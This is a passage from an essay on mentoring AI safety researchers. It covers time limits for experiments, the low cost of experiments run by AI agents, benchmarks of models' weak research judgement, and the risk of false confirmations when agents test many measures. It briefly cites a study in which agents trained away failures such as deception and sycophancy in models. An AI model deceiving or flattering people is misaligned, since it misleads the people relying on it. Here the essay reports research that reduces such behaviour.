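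The last limit is on time. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on their image editor, which is longer than many mentees have for a whole project. A mentor might allow two weeks out of ten for running a test. A cap alone would worsen the problem by encouraging mentees to choose quick tests, so it should apply only to the experiment. Mentees could still derive a prediction that would take a year's work or a larger network to test, and leave the testing to someone else.

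### What changes when AI does the experiments

These limits all assume that a mentee's time is scarce. In 2026, AI agents made experiments much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose methods and data for training away ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced each kind. According to *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), running the underlying model cost about $4 an hour for each agent. This figure excludes other costs, such as the processors used for training, so it isn't comparable with the full cost of employing a researcher.

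In an earlier experiment, Anthropic studied how a weaker model can train a stronger one. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that nine of its Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between weak and ideal supervision in five days, at a total cost of $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in seven days.

McDougall's team had ten experiments and one person to code them. If each took an agent 40 hours, all ten would cost about $1,600 at the lower rate, plus computing time, which is cheap for networks that small. Proofs also take less work now. Lorell's new proof about natural latents took about a month with AI models.

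If an agent can write and run the code, mentees should feel less pressure to choose a question that a beginner can test in a few weeks, and people who struggled with the practical sessions, as Rohan did, can get their predictions checked. But agents are most useful when there is a score to improve, so they may strengthen the pull towards whatever researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could study those ten failures because public benchmarks for them already existed, though Anthropic cautions that evaluations of this kind are only proxies for misalignment in the real world. Modularity had no ready-made score, and using more agents wouldn't have helped McDougall's team determine whether Q was the right one.

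AI models are also much less help in deciding which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, or about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so even the best score is only weak evidence of any ability.

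The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed, and it covers only proposals for experimental work. The gap could be larger or smaller for theory. Other tests give similar results, though. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51 percent on choices about research. They scored 58 percent on one set of engineering choices and 36 percent on another, so research choices aren't always harder than engineering ones.

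*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI models with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

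When a mentee has to turn a theory into a prediction, the task is close to getting from a general direction to a concrete approach. So letting a model choose the prediction would probably be a mistake, even if the model runs the experiment and checks the proof. This is an inference from tests on other kinds of research, none of which involved mentees.

Cheap experiments also make it more important to fix the prediction in advance. If each combination of measure and threshold has a 20 percent chance of seeming to confirm a false theory, a mentee who tries eight by hand will usually get at least one misleading success. An agent could try thirty overnight, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

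1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.999

A mentee who uses agents should choose the measure and the threshold before giving them access to the network, and ask them to log every combination they try.
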